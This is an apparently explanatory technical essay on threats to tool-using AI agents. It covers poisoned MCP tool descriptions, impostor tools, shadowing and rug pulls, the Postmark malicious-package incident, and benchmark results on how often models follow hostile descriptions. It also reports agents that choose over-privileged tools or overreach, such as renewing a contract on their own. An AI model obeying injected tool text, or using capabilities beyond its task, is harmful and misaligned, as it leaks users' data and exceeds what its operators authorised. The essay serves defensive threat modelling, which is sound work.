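# Threats to AI agents that call external tools: tool injection, allowlist tampering and capability sprawl

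## How an agent uses tools, and what a threat model of it contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that do things such as send an email or query a database. A language model without tools only produces text, which somebody has to act on before it can do any damage. An agent with tools acts by itself, so its safety depends on which tools it can see, which it may use, and what those tools can do.

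Each of these can go wrong while the agent is running. Tool injection puts a hostile tool, or hostile text in a tool's definition, among the tools an agent can see. Allowlist tampering is an unauthorised change to the list of servers, tools, commands or destinations that an agent may use, or to what an entry on that list refers to. Capability sprawl is the accumulation of capabilities (actions the agent can cause through its tools and credentials) beyond what the task needs, and it usually happens without an attacker. These three names are descriptive and do not come from a standard. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, covers many of the same threats under supply-chain compromise, control and audit tampering, and tool misuse.

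As an example, take a customer-support agent with five tools.

| Tool | What a call does | What comes back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Fetches a customer's message | Text by anyone who can file a ticket |
| search_manual | Searches the product manual | Text by the company |
| lookup_customer | Reads a customer's record | Personal data, some of it typed in by customers |
| draft_reply | Saves a draft answer | A confirmation |
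| send_email | Sends a message outside the company | A confirmation |

Anyone can file a ticket, so read_ticket brings strangers' words into the system. And send_email lets the company's words, and its data, out.

### One tool call, from start to finish

The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. It first collects the tool definitions, which give the model each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. For lookup_customer, the description might be "Returns the account record for a given customer number", and the input format would have a field for that number.

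A developer can write these definitions into the application, but many agents fetch them from other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The official overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the AI application the host. The host opens one client connection to each server, requests the server's list of tools, and merges the lists into a single registry for the model. A server may add or modify tools at any time during a session, and a host that has subscribed to change notices refreshes its registry as soon as one arrives. The tools available to the model can therefore differ from the ones someone approved earlier.

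Next the model reads the definitions, which reach it as ordinary prompt text, together with the user's request. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, function definitions go into the system message, where developers usually also put their own standing instructions. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which the interface combines the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplied into one system prompt. The model gets a tool's description but never its code, so if the description of lookup_customer is false, nothing in the definition will reveal that.

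The model then proposes a call by emitting a structured request that contains the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The request has no effect until other software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own".

A component outside the model, called an enforcement point, can permit or refuse each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. It might compare the call with the allowlist or hold it until a person approves. MCP does not guarantee that an enforcement point exists. In the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from. A buyer can therefore infer very little about enforcement from a product's support for MCP.

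The July 2026 version of the protocol makes enforcement easier to build. Requests sent over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The arguments appear only in the body unless the server's developer has marked them for copying into headers. A gateway that checks only the name cannot distinguish an email to the customer from an email to a stranger.

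If the enforcement point permits the call, the host routes it to the right server and the tool runs. The target system may still reject the credentials sent with the call. The result then returns to the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The model either proposes another call or finishes.

The support agent might repeat this loop five times for one ticket: it reads the ticket, searches the manual, looks up the customer, drafts a reply and sends it. Each result is added to the input for the next choice, so whatever a stranger wrote in the ticket is still in the model's input when it decides what to email and to whom.

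Some tools do not follow this path. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own infrastructure, and according to its documentation, the model can make several rounds of these calls before the customer's application receives a response. An enforcement point in the customer's own harness usually acts too late to stop these calls, so the customer's main decision is whether to enable the tool at all.

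### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the AI system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model does.

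The comparison in his title is with SQL injection, the best-known flaw of this family, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Engineers can fix that with a parameterised query, which passes the user's input to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. The fix works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the stranger's ticket as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

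David C argues from how the models work that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He accepts that marking untrusted passages, training models to prioritize real instructions and detecting attacks can make prompt injection less likely to succeed. He is more skeptical of filters that search for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

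One way to think of the model is as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Norman Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer could write debugging output to any file the user named, and it also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user who had no right to write to the system's billing file named it for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. This broke no access rules, because the compiler had permission to write to the file and nothing checked whether the user did.

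The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger can put a customer's number in a ticket, and the agent has permission to read that customer's record. A programmer could fix the compiler by making it check the user's own permission before opening the file. The agent is harder to fix because the text it reads can influence what it chooses to do, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that the trick will sometimes work and limiting the consequences. He cites a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent that has read a customer's ticket should be able to do only what the company would let that customer do, so it could read that customer's record but no one else's.

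A confused deputy is also hard to spot afterwards. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent security, opens with a hypothetical coding agent that reads a poisoned issue report, leaks the developer's cloud credentials and destroys the project's history. The agent uses the developer's own permissions, so the log shows a series of ordinary tool calls.

### The parts of a threat model

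A threat model is an organised account of how a system could be harmed. It lists the assets (what is worth protecting), the adversaries (who or what might cause harm), the entry points (where adversaries can influence the system) and the trust boundaries (where information or authority passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust). OpenAI's guide describes a method of tracing the path from untrusted text to a requested action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the action's effect. Without such a boundary, the only protection is the model's good behaviour.

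*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, lists an agent's assets as the sensitive data it can reach, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. For the support agent, these are the customer records, the database and mail credentials, the host computer, and the assurance that it answers tickets and does nothing else. I would list the entry points as ticket text, tool results, tool definitions, and the configuration that holds the allowlist.

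The trust boundaries lie where ticket text enters the model's context, where a proposed call leaves the model, and where the tool passes the call to the database or mail system. At the second boundary, Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything runs. The survey also places the system prompt inside the agent's trusted core and the output of tools and plug-ins outside it. Tool definitions fit this division badly because they go into the system prompt even though a third party may have written them, so a poisoned description starts inside the trusted core.

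Four adversaries matter for the tool layer:

- An outside author of content writes something the agent will read, such as a ticket, a web page or a document. This person needs no account and no access to the agent.
- A tool publisher controls a tool's definition, its code, or both. The publisher may be hostile from the start, or an attacker may have taken over an honest publisher's service.
- Someone with write access to configuration can change which tools the agent loads and which calls the enforcement point permits. An employee can do this by mistake as well as on purpose.
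- The agent itself, when mistaken, can cause harm that nobody intended.

The first three correspond to classes in Dehghantanha's survey. The last involves no attacker, but OpenAI's guide shows why it belongs on the list. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits. But renewal commits the company to a new contract, which was never part of the task, and a control that only looks for malicious text would not catch this.

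The research is stronger evidence for this list of adversaries than for any estimate of how often each appears. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 37 were preprints. Eleven presented attacks and two dealt with operations.

### Which calls can happen

A simple formula helps to keep the three threats apart. Treat a call as a tool together with its arguments, so that emailing one address and emailing another are two different calls. Then:

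R = E ∩ A ∩ C

The set of calls that can happen is R = E ∩ A ∩ C, where E is the set of calls the exposed tools offer, A is the set the allowlist permits, and C is the set the credentials and target systems accept. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a call can happen only if it is in all three sets. The formula is an explanatory device, not a published standard.

Suppose a stranger submits a ticket requesting another customer's record. The lookup_customer tool takes any customer number, so the call is in E. If the allowlist names tools but ignores their arguments, the call is in A. If the database credential can read every record, the call is also in C, and therefore in R. Restricting send_email to the address on the ticket would not help, because that address is the stranger's. The injected text steers the model towards a call that was already in R.

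The company can remove the call by shrinking any one of the sets. After verifying which customer filed the ticket, it could issue a credential that reads only that customer's record (C). It could also have the enforcement point check the customer number (A), or rebuild the tool so that the harness fills in the customer number and the model can't supply one (E). OpenAI's developer guide already recommends this last design, in which the model doesn't supply arguments the application knows, as a way to make function calling work better.

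Allowlist tampering enlarges A. If the list grows from A to A′, the calls that become possible are those in (A′ \ A) ∩ E ∩ C, which are the newly permitted calls that the tools already offer and the credentials already cover. Suppose the server behind lookup_customer adds a sixth tool, export_customers, which is not on the allowlist. An attacker could add it with one edit, but this would let the agent export the whole customer database only if the agent's credential covers a full export.

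Tool injection can steer the model's choice, as the ticket did, or add a new tool to E. C offers little protection against a hostile tool, because the attacker owns the target system and it will accept whatever the model sends, so the allowlist has to block the tool.

Capability sprawl is the growth of all three sets through ordinary additions, such as another server, a broader allowlist entry or a credential with wider scope. Each addition may have a sensible reason, but together they increase the damage that a single tampered entry or misleading ticket can cause.

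The formula is a simplification. The three sets are not fully independent, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's authorisation permits, so narrowing C can narrow E. The formula also assumes that an enforcement point checks every call against A, which is often untrue of tools that run on a provider's infrastructure. It considers each call separately, so it doesn't capture cases where two calls that may each be acceptable, such as reading a record and sending an email, together leak data. Finally, it counts calls without weighing the harm each could do. An agent with one badly chosen call in R can have a larger effective blast radius, OpenAI's term for the harm still possible after all enforced controls are applied, than an agent with thousands of harmless searches.

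## Tool injection: hostile tools and hostile tool descriptions

In tool injection, an attacker can put text in a tool's definition, which the model reads before it chooses its first call. The text can therefore influence an agent that never calls the attacker's tool. The attacker only needs to control one server that the agent connects to, and doesn't need access to the company's own systems.

Invariant Labs, a security company, disclosed the best-known version on 6 April 2025 and called it a tool poisoning attack, according to *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that sorts 31 attacks on MCP agents into four groups. Research papers on MCP mostly use "tool poisoning" for hostile text in a tool's definition. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the phrase more broadly. Its entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) covers the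 compromise of any benign tool that an agent already uses, including hidden logic in the tool's code. A vendor that claims to protect against tool poisoning may mean only hostile text in definitions.

### Hostile results and command injection

Hostile text can also reach the model inside a tool's result, as it did in the ticket that asked for another customer's record. That text arrives only after the agent has called read_ticket, and anyone who can file a ticket can write it. A poisoned definition is present before any call and reappears in every session until someone removes the tool, but its author has to control the server. Guo and colleagues call hostile definitions "direct tool injection" and hostile data from outside "indirect tool injection", which is mostly the same as ordinary indirect prompt injection.

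An attack text written for a tool result can fail in a tool description. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MCPTox*, a benchmark of hostile tool descriptions, using attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results. When these texts were moved into descriptions, they succeeded against the model Qwen3-8b 0.1% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 0.0% with it off. Texts written as descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that a result stands out because it is the newest text in the model's context, while a description is one entry in a long list. Although they made this comparison on only one model, a vendor's good score against hostile results is poor evidence about hostile descriptions.

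Command injection is a flaw in which a tool's code passes outside text to the operating system as a command. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, cites CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the client package mcp-remote. A hostile server could send a crafted web address during login, and the package would run part of it as a command on the user's machine. The attack does not involve the language model, and a programmer can remove the flaw by correcting the code.

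*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, makes the same distinction. The model reads a server's tool descriptions as trusted context, while the server is ordinary code with ordinary flaws. A code review that finds no command injection can therefore pass a server whose descriptions are hostile.

Six of the 38 entries in *MCP-38* describe tool injection. They cover four forms: a poisoned description, a tool that imitates a trusted one, a description that changes how the model uses another tool, and a tool that turns hostile after approval. Shen and colleagues included only threats that someone had already carried out, in a laboratory or in production. An entry is therefore evidence that an attack can work, but not of how common it is.

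### A poisoned description

In the simplest form of tool injection, an attacker adds a malicious instruction to a tool's otherwise normal description. The attacker is either the tool's publisher or an intruder who has taken over the publisher's server. The model receives the instruction with the rest of the server's tool list, before it calls any tool.

People often see less of a tool's description than the model does. Guo and colleagues note that users can't directly see the hidden instructions, and Shen and colleagues add that an attacker can use characters that a screen doesn't display. The hostile text can also be outside the main description. A tool's input format has titles, default values and a description for each argument, and the model reads all of these. Shen and colleagues cite a demonstration by CyberArk, another security company, in which an instruction succeeded from an extra,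 non-standard field of the definition, where a reviewer who read only the main description would have missed it.

Checking a call's format confirms that it has the arguments the tool requires and that each is of the right type. Suppose a poisoned description leads the support agent to look up a customer unrelated to the ticket. The call to lookup_customer passes because its one argument is a valid customer number. Checking the format of the tool definitions themselves helps a little more, because a strict check would reject CyberArk's extra field. But the description field has to accept free text, so a hostile sentence there would still pass.

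### A tool that imitates a trusted name

An attacker can also publish a tool that imitates one the company trusts. The attacker doesn't have to compromise anyone the company relies on, but someone has to connect the fake tool, for example a developer who picks the wrong package from a public registry.

If the genuine tool is also connected, the model chooses between the two by how well each name and description fits the request. Shen and colleagues give the example of a support desk whose genuine tool is called create_support_ticket. The attacker registers generate_support_incident, with a description that promises extras such as automatic severity ratings, and the tool sends the text of each ticket to the attacker. They list preference manipulation separately. In that attack, a tool doesn't copy another tool's name but uses words like "recommended" or "fastest" to get the model to choose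 it. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, since an honest publisher also wants the model to choose its tool.

The model receives the impostor's name and description with the rest of the tool list, although a person may have made the decisive mistake earlier by installing the package. A format check doesn't help, because the attacker wrote the input format and a correct call to the impostor matches it. The allowlist therefore has to keep the impostor out. An entry that names both the server and the tool will exclude an impostor from another server, but an entry with only the tool's name may let it in.

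### A description that changes how the model uses another tool

A hostile description can contain a rule about another server's tool, which researchers call shadowing. The attacker needs control of only one server connected to the agent, and leaves the trusted tool, its code and its server unchanged. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not isolate servers from one another by default. Shadowing works because all their descriptions therefore end up in the same context.

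Suppose the company gives its support agent a sixth tool, delivery_status, from a courier-tracking service. The tool's description explains how to look up a parcel, but it also contains an invented rule that every outgoing email must be copied to an archive address, which belongs to an attacker. A customer then writes in about a refund. The agent reads her ticket, looks up her record, drafts a reply and sends it with the attacker's address in the copy field.

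The agent has not called delivery_status, so the courier service's logs contain nothing unusual. The log for send_email records a normal reply with one extra recipient. A format check passes the email because the copy field exists and holds a properly formed address.

As with the ticket that asked for another customer's record, the call was already in R, the set of calls that can happen. Limiting recipients to the address on the ticket would block this attack because the attacker is a third party, but it would not have helped in the earlier case.

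### A tool that turns hostile after approval

A tool can be harmless when the company reviews it and hostile a month later. Researchers call this a rug pull. Anyone who can update the tool can do it, including a publisher who planned it from the start or an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account. MITRE's AML.T0110 fits this form of attack best, because it concerns benign tools already in the agent's environment. MITRE classes it as a persistence technique, meaning that it gives the attacker lasting influence over the agent.

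In a worked example Microsoft published in June 2026, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent uses a database of approved suppliers, an email connector, and an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner reviews the outside server and approves it for production, but nobody does a separate security review.

Later, a developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description that the model reads now includes an instruction, disguised as a fraud-prevention requirement, to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and include the summary in each request to check bank details. If the agent's configuration does not require fresh approval when a description changes, the new text takes effect without review.

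An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends a summary of them to the outside server, which returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Each step is within the agent's normal permissions, because the analyst may read the invoices and the company has approved the server.

In Microsoft's example, the agent passes the invoice summary as an additional argument. A check against the tool's current input format can miss this, because the server supplies both the format and the description, and its owner can add an optional field for the summary in the same update. A check against the format that the company originally approved would reject the new field, but it would still miss a summary placed in an existing free-text field, such as one for notes. Pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version of a tool, is meant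 to address this problem.

Microsoft presents the example as an attack pattern and names no affected organisation. It claims to have seen the underlying techniques used against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but gives no numbers. The post also recommends Microsoft's own security products at each stage. It is good evidence of how such an attack would proceed, but does little to establish how often these attacks happen.

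When the hostile change is in the tool's code, it never reaches the model. The definition the model reads stays accurate, and the model calls the tool correctly.

### The Postmark incident

The best-documented real case was a change of this kind. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains an official MCP server. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that someone had copied the official code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address on a domain linked to the package's developer.

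The incident combines an imitated name with a change after approval. A format check would have passed every call, because the model supplied a correct recipient, subject and message. The tool added the hidden recipient after the call had passed any enforcement point. The formula for R misses this kind of harm because it counts only the calls an agent can make, on the assumption that a tool does only what its definition describes.

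Koi describes a tool that had earned its users' trust over months and fifteen clean versions, but the dates in other accounts suggest a much shorter period. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September, and both ThaiCERT and The Hacker News (2025) date the hostile version to 17 September. If ThaiCERT is right, the clean period lasted two days. The difference matters because a waiting period for new packages would have worked well against a change made after two days but badly against one made after months.

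The size of the harm is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It counted about 1,500 downloads a week, then guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and one organisation can download a package many times. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that does not remove copies already installed.

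MITRE ATLAS cites this case in its entry on a supply-chain technique, *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005). *AI Agent Tool* states that adversaries have used a poisoned MCP server to take private user data, but its reference for that statement is Koi's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The entry also explains that tools attract attackers because compromising one can give access to whatever the agent's other tools can reach.

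ATLAS classifies the evidence for hostile descriptions differently from that for hostile code. In PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of the ATLAS records, *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration* is labelled an "incident", while *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool*, which records a demonstration by Invariant Labs, is labelled an "exercise". The named real-world case involved hostile code, and most of the laboratory research concerns hostile text.

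### How often models follow hostile descriptions

*MCPTox* (August 2025) is the largest of these laboratory tests with results for each model. Wang and colleagues gathered 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, placed the whole list in the model's system prompt, and gave the model a harmless request. They recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what arguments. The poisoned tool never ran, and an attack counted as a success only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

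They report 1,348 test cases, but their totals for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. They ran the cases on 16 models and tested four of these both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 20 settings. In reasoning mode, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle at 34.3%. The lowest rate was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b without reasoning.

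Models almost never recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the hostile text were not there. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the call would be easy to notice, but the agent has still run a hostile tool.

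Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks that altered one argument of a call the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that diverted the model to an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed purpose, and 26.7% when the hostile text took effect during another task. The delivery_status example is an attack of the first type. Wang and colleagues suggest that this type is harder to detect because the call still looks like what the user asked for.

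These percentages don't translate directly into the risk to a deployed agent. The tests measured which calls a model proposed, with no enforcement point to refuse them and no person to approve them, so a well-controlled agent should do better. But the researchers wrote their attack texts from general templates and did not tune them against any particular defence. A determined attacker could tune them, and would probably succeed more often. The percentages also exclude cases where a model's output was invalid, which makes them comparable between models but means they are not shares of all attempts.

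It is also unclear how many hostile definitions are in circulation. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 5.5% of which showed signs of tool poisoning. A suspicious definition does not establish that its author meant harm or that anyone was harmed.

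### What applications check and what they show the user

The application around the model could inspect a tool definition for hostile text before the model reads it, or show the user what a tool call contains. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested whether seven applications did either. They call these applications clients, though most are hosts in MCP's vocabulary.

The researchers connected each application to a hostile server on an isolated machine and made an ordinary request. The server's tools attempted four attacks: reading sensitive files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and running a script from the internet. They classed each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe.

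| Application | Model used | Checked tool descriptions | Showed a call's arguments | Safe / partial / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Partly | Yes | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
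| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | No | Very little | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | No | Very little | 0 / 0 / 4 |

Five of the seven applications passed descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked only in part. This can expose private files, as the file-reading test shows. The hostile tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along in a spare argument. In Cursor, the agent followed these instructions when the user asked for a sum, with no on-screen warning that the call also contained the files' contents.

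An approval dialog is supposed to catch this. Huang and colleagues found that the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline included every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long value. This seems inconsistent with the high mark they give Cline for showing arguments. They also point out that people who approve many calls a day stop reading them carefully.

Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They say they used the same model in every application except Gemini CLI, but their list of versions shows that Cursor ran several models and Langflow ran a different Claude model. Cursor's poor result could therefore come from the application, the models, or both.

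Some of the good results are also hard to credit to the application. Continue had three safe outcomes even though it neither checked descriptions nor had any way of detecting injected instructions, most likely because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the deceptive link because they run in a text terminal, which the researchers treated as unable to display one. The study gives a single verdict for each pairing of application and attack, so it can't show how often a safe result would hold up if the attack were repeated.

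A firmer finding is that the same model performed differently in different applications, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Desktop was safe against the file-reading attack, but Claude Code was only partly safe.

### Whether better models will ignore hostile descriptions

A natural objection is that this problem is temporary. Models are improving quickly, and a model that understands its situation should recognise that a courier-tracking tool should not set rules for email.

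The client tests offer some support for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 3% of the attacks in *MCPTox*. In the later tests, Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the sensitive files even though it had permission to open them. Training may well have made the newer model more resistant. But Huang and colleagues used only four attacks, with conspicuous targets such as a file of secrets or a download from a web address containing "attacker".

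Another reason for caution is that all four of those attacks marked their instructions with a capitalised tag demanding attention, a device familiar from earlier demonstrations. In *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues found that a tag of this kind raised the average attack success rate across models by 2 percentage points but lowered it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For attacks that altered an argument, the success rate against that model fell from 47.7% to 6.4% with the tag and rose to 53.7% with a different stock phrase. The paper does not discuss this result. One explanation is that the model had learned to distrust the tag but not the request. If so, good results against tagged attacks are little evidence that a model would resist the same attacks without the tag.

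Wang and colleagues also conclude from the *MCPTox* measurements that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The four Qwen3 models provide the cleanest comparison, since each ran with its reasoning mode both on and off.

| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
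| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning roughly tripled the attacks' average success rate, and it raised the rate for every model. Model size had a much less regular effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was safer than the 32-billion one. The pattern was even less consistent across companies. Attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than half as often as against Phi-4, a much smaller model. Some weak models may also have low rates because they cannot carry out the attacker's instruction, rather than because they resist it. In these tests, greater capability did not reliably protect a model, and in one family, reasoning improved performance but made the models easier to attack.

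The percentages in both studies come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and a newer model could do considerably better or worse.

The model would also have to learn something harder than the objection implies. It can't ignore all instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain many of them. The description of send_email might tell the model to look up the customer's preferred address first, or to copy the account manager on any message about a refund. These instructions have the same form as the attacker's invented archive rule. To tell them apart, the model needs to know who is entitled to set the company's email policy, and it can't learn that from the wording of a description.

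Even a low success rate can add up, because the attacker writes a poisoned description once and it is present every time the agent runs. Suppose the delivery_status description works on 1% of tickets. A support agent may handle 200 tickets in a day, and if each is an independent trial, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real tickets are not fully independent, since the same model reads the same description each time, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

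Better models can reduce the risk from hostile text, but they cannot protect against a tool like postmark-mcp. Its definition gave no sign of trouble, the model called it correctly, and the theft happened in code outside the model's context.

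## Capability sprawl: how an agent comes to hold more reach than its task needs

Capability sprawl happens when people grant an agent tools and permissions that its task doesn't need, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Hostile text in a ticket or a tool description usually steers an agent towards calls it can already make, so the extra tools and permissions give an attacker more ways to misuse it.

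Sprawl differs from privilege escalation, which Chen and colleagues define as an agent or tool gaining access beyond its granted capabilities. Escalation normally requires an attacker to get past a control. With sprawl, authorized people granted every capability, so a monitoring system that looks for broken rules won't find any.

A long list of tools isn't necessarily sprawl either. Suppose the company gave its support agent forty tools, each searching the manual for one product. The agent's reach would barely grow, because all forty would return the company's own text and change nothing. A single tool that could run any database command would extend its reach much further. The security vendor PolicyLayer (2026) found that among MCP servers with any destructive tools, the top tenth held 39.4% of those tools. These servers were mostly large integrations, such as identity providers and project-management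 platforms, where one or two functions among hundreds could do serious damage. The model receives all the functions in one flat list, with no sign of which are dangerous.

### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

A related concept is excessive agency, a term used by OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. This covers mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP gives three root causes.

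The first is excessive functionality, where a tool can do things the task doesn't require. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents in a repository, but the third-party extension they choose can also modify and delete them.

A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access to the system behind it than its task needs. A tool that should only read a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. OWASP also gives the example of a tool that serves one user but logs in with an account that can open everyone's files.

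An agent has excessive autonomy when high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without confirmation. This increases what the agent can complete by itself, even though it adds no new tool or credential.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chose a plug-in that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, using a read-only credential, or making the user press "send" on every message. In the earlier formula R = E ∩ A ∩ C, the first fix shrinks E, the second shrinks C and the third shrinks A.

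Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks to language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells agent security, describes the 2026 edition as the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He claims that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. A buyer still can't tell from the ranking how likely a particular agent is to cause harm.

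### How the extra reach accumulates

Sprawl arises partly because developers usually connect a whole server, even when they need only one of its tools. A company that wants its support agent to check an order's status might connect its sales platform, which also gives the agent tools to issue refunds, change delivery addresses and close accounts. *Prompts Don't Protect*, a 2026 paper on access control for agents, describes single agents with access to hundreds of tools for payments, software development, analytics and storage. It also points out that MCP has no built-in way to restrict an agent's tools by the agent's identity or role. A server's developer can tailor the tool list to the caller, but the protocol leaves that choice to the developer.

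Credentials tend to become broader in a similar way. A developer preparing a demonstration may switch to an administrator's credential because the database keeps rejecting a narrower one. If the project then goes into production, nobody has an immediate reason to replace a credential that works. Shen and colleagues describe how permissions also accumulate in MCP servers, where developers add them for new features but don't remove them when those features are retired.

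An update can also add reach to a tool that someone has already reviewed. OpenAI warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action or a new destination tomorrow. The publisher may be honest, unlike in a rug pull, but the agent still gains a capability that nobody at the company has assessed. This is more likely when a server is configured to fetch its latest version each time the agent loads it.

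Finally, people leave old tools connected. In OWASP's example, developers try a plug-in, replace it with a better one, and never remove the original. The agent can still call the original, and its credential may still work, but probably nobody is following its updates.

These additions persist because people notice missing capabilities much faster than surplus ones. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, the work stops and someone complains, whereas an unneeded permission causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

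### Agents do use capabilities they don't need

Sprawl would be less dangerous if agents ignored their surplus tools. The benchmark *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models would choose the narrowest option that could do a job. The tests had no attacker and covered requests about email, online shopping and files. They used skills, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and what it may do along the way.

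In the first test, the model chose one skill from a library of twenty. Across 600 requests, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and in nearly all failures the model chose a skill with more privilege than the request needed. In the second test, the model received a skill and chose tools to carry it out. Over 1,543 requests, models chose tools beyond the minimum set between 43.8% and 61.2% of the time.

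These figures probably overstate how often an agent would do something dangerous. Li and colleagues deliberately made the broader options tempting, for instance by having them require fewer arguments, and in the first test they didn't tell the models to prefer lower privilege. Their second test also counted any tool outside the minimum set as over-privileged, even if it was harmless. The first test is more informative, because a model failed for over-privilege only if it chose a skill at a higher level.

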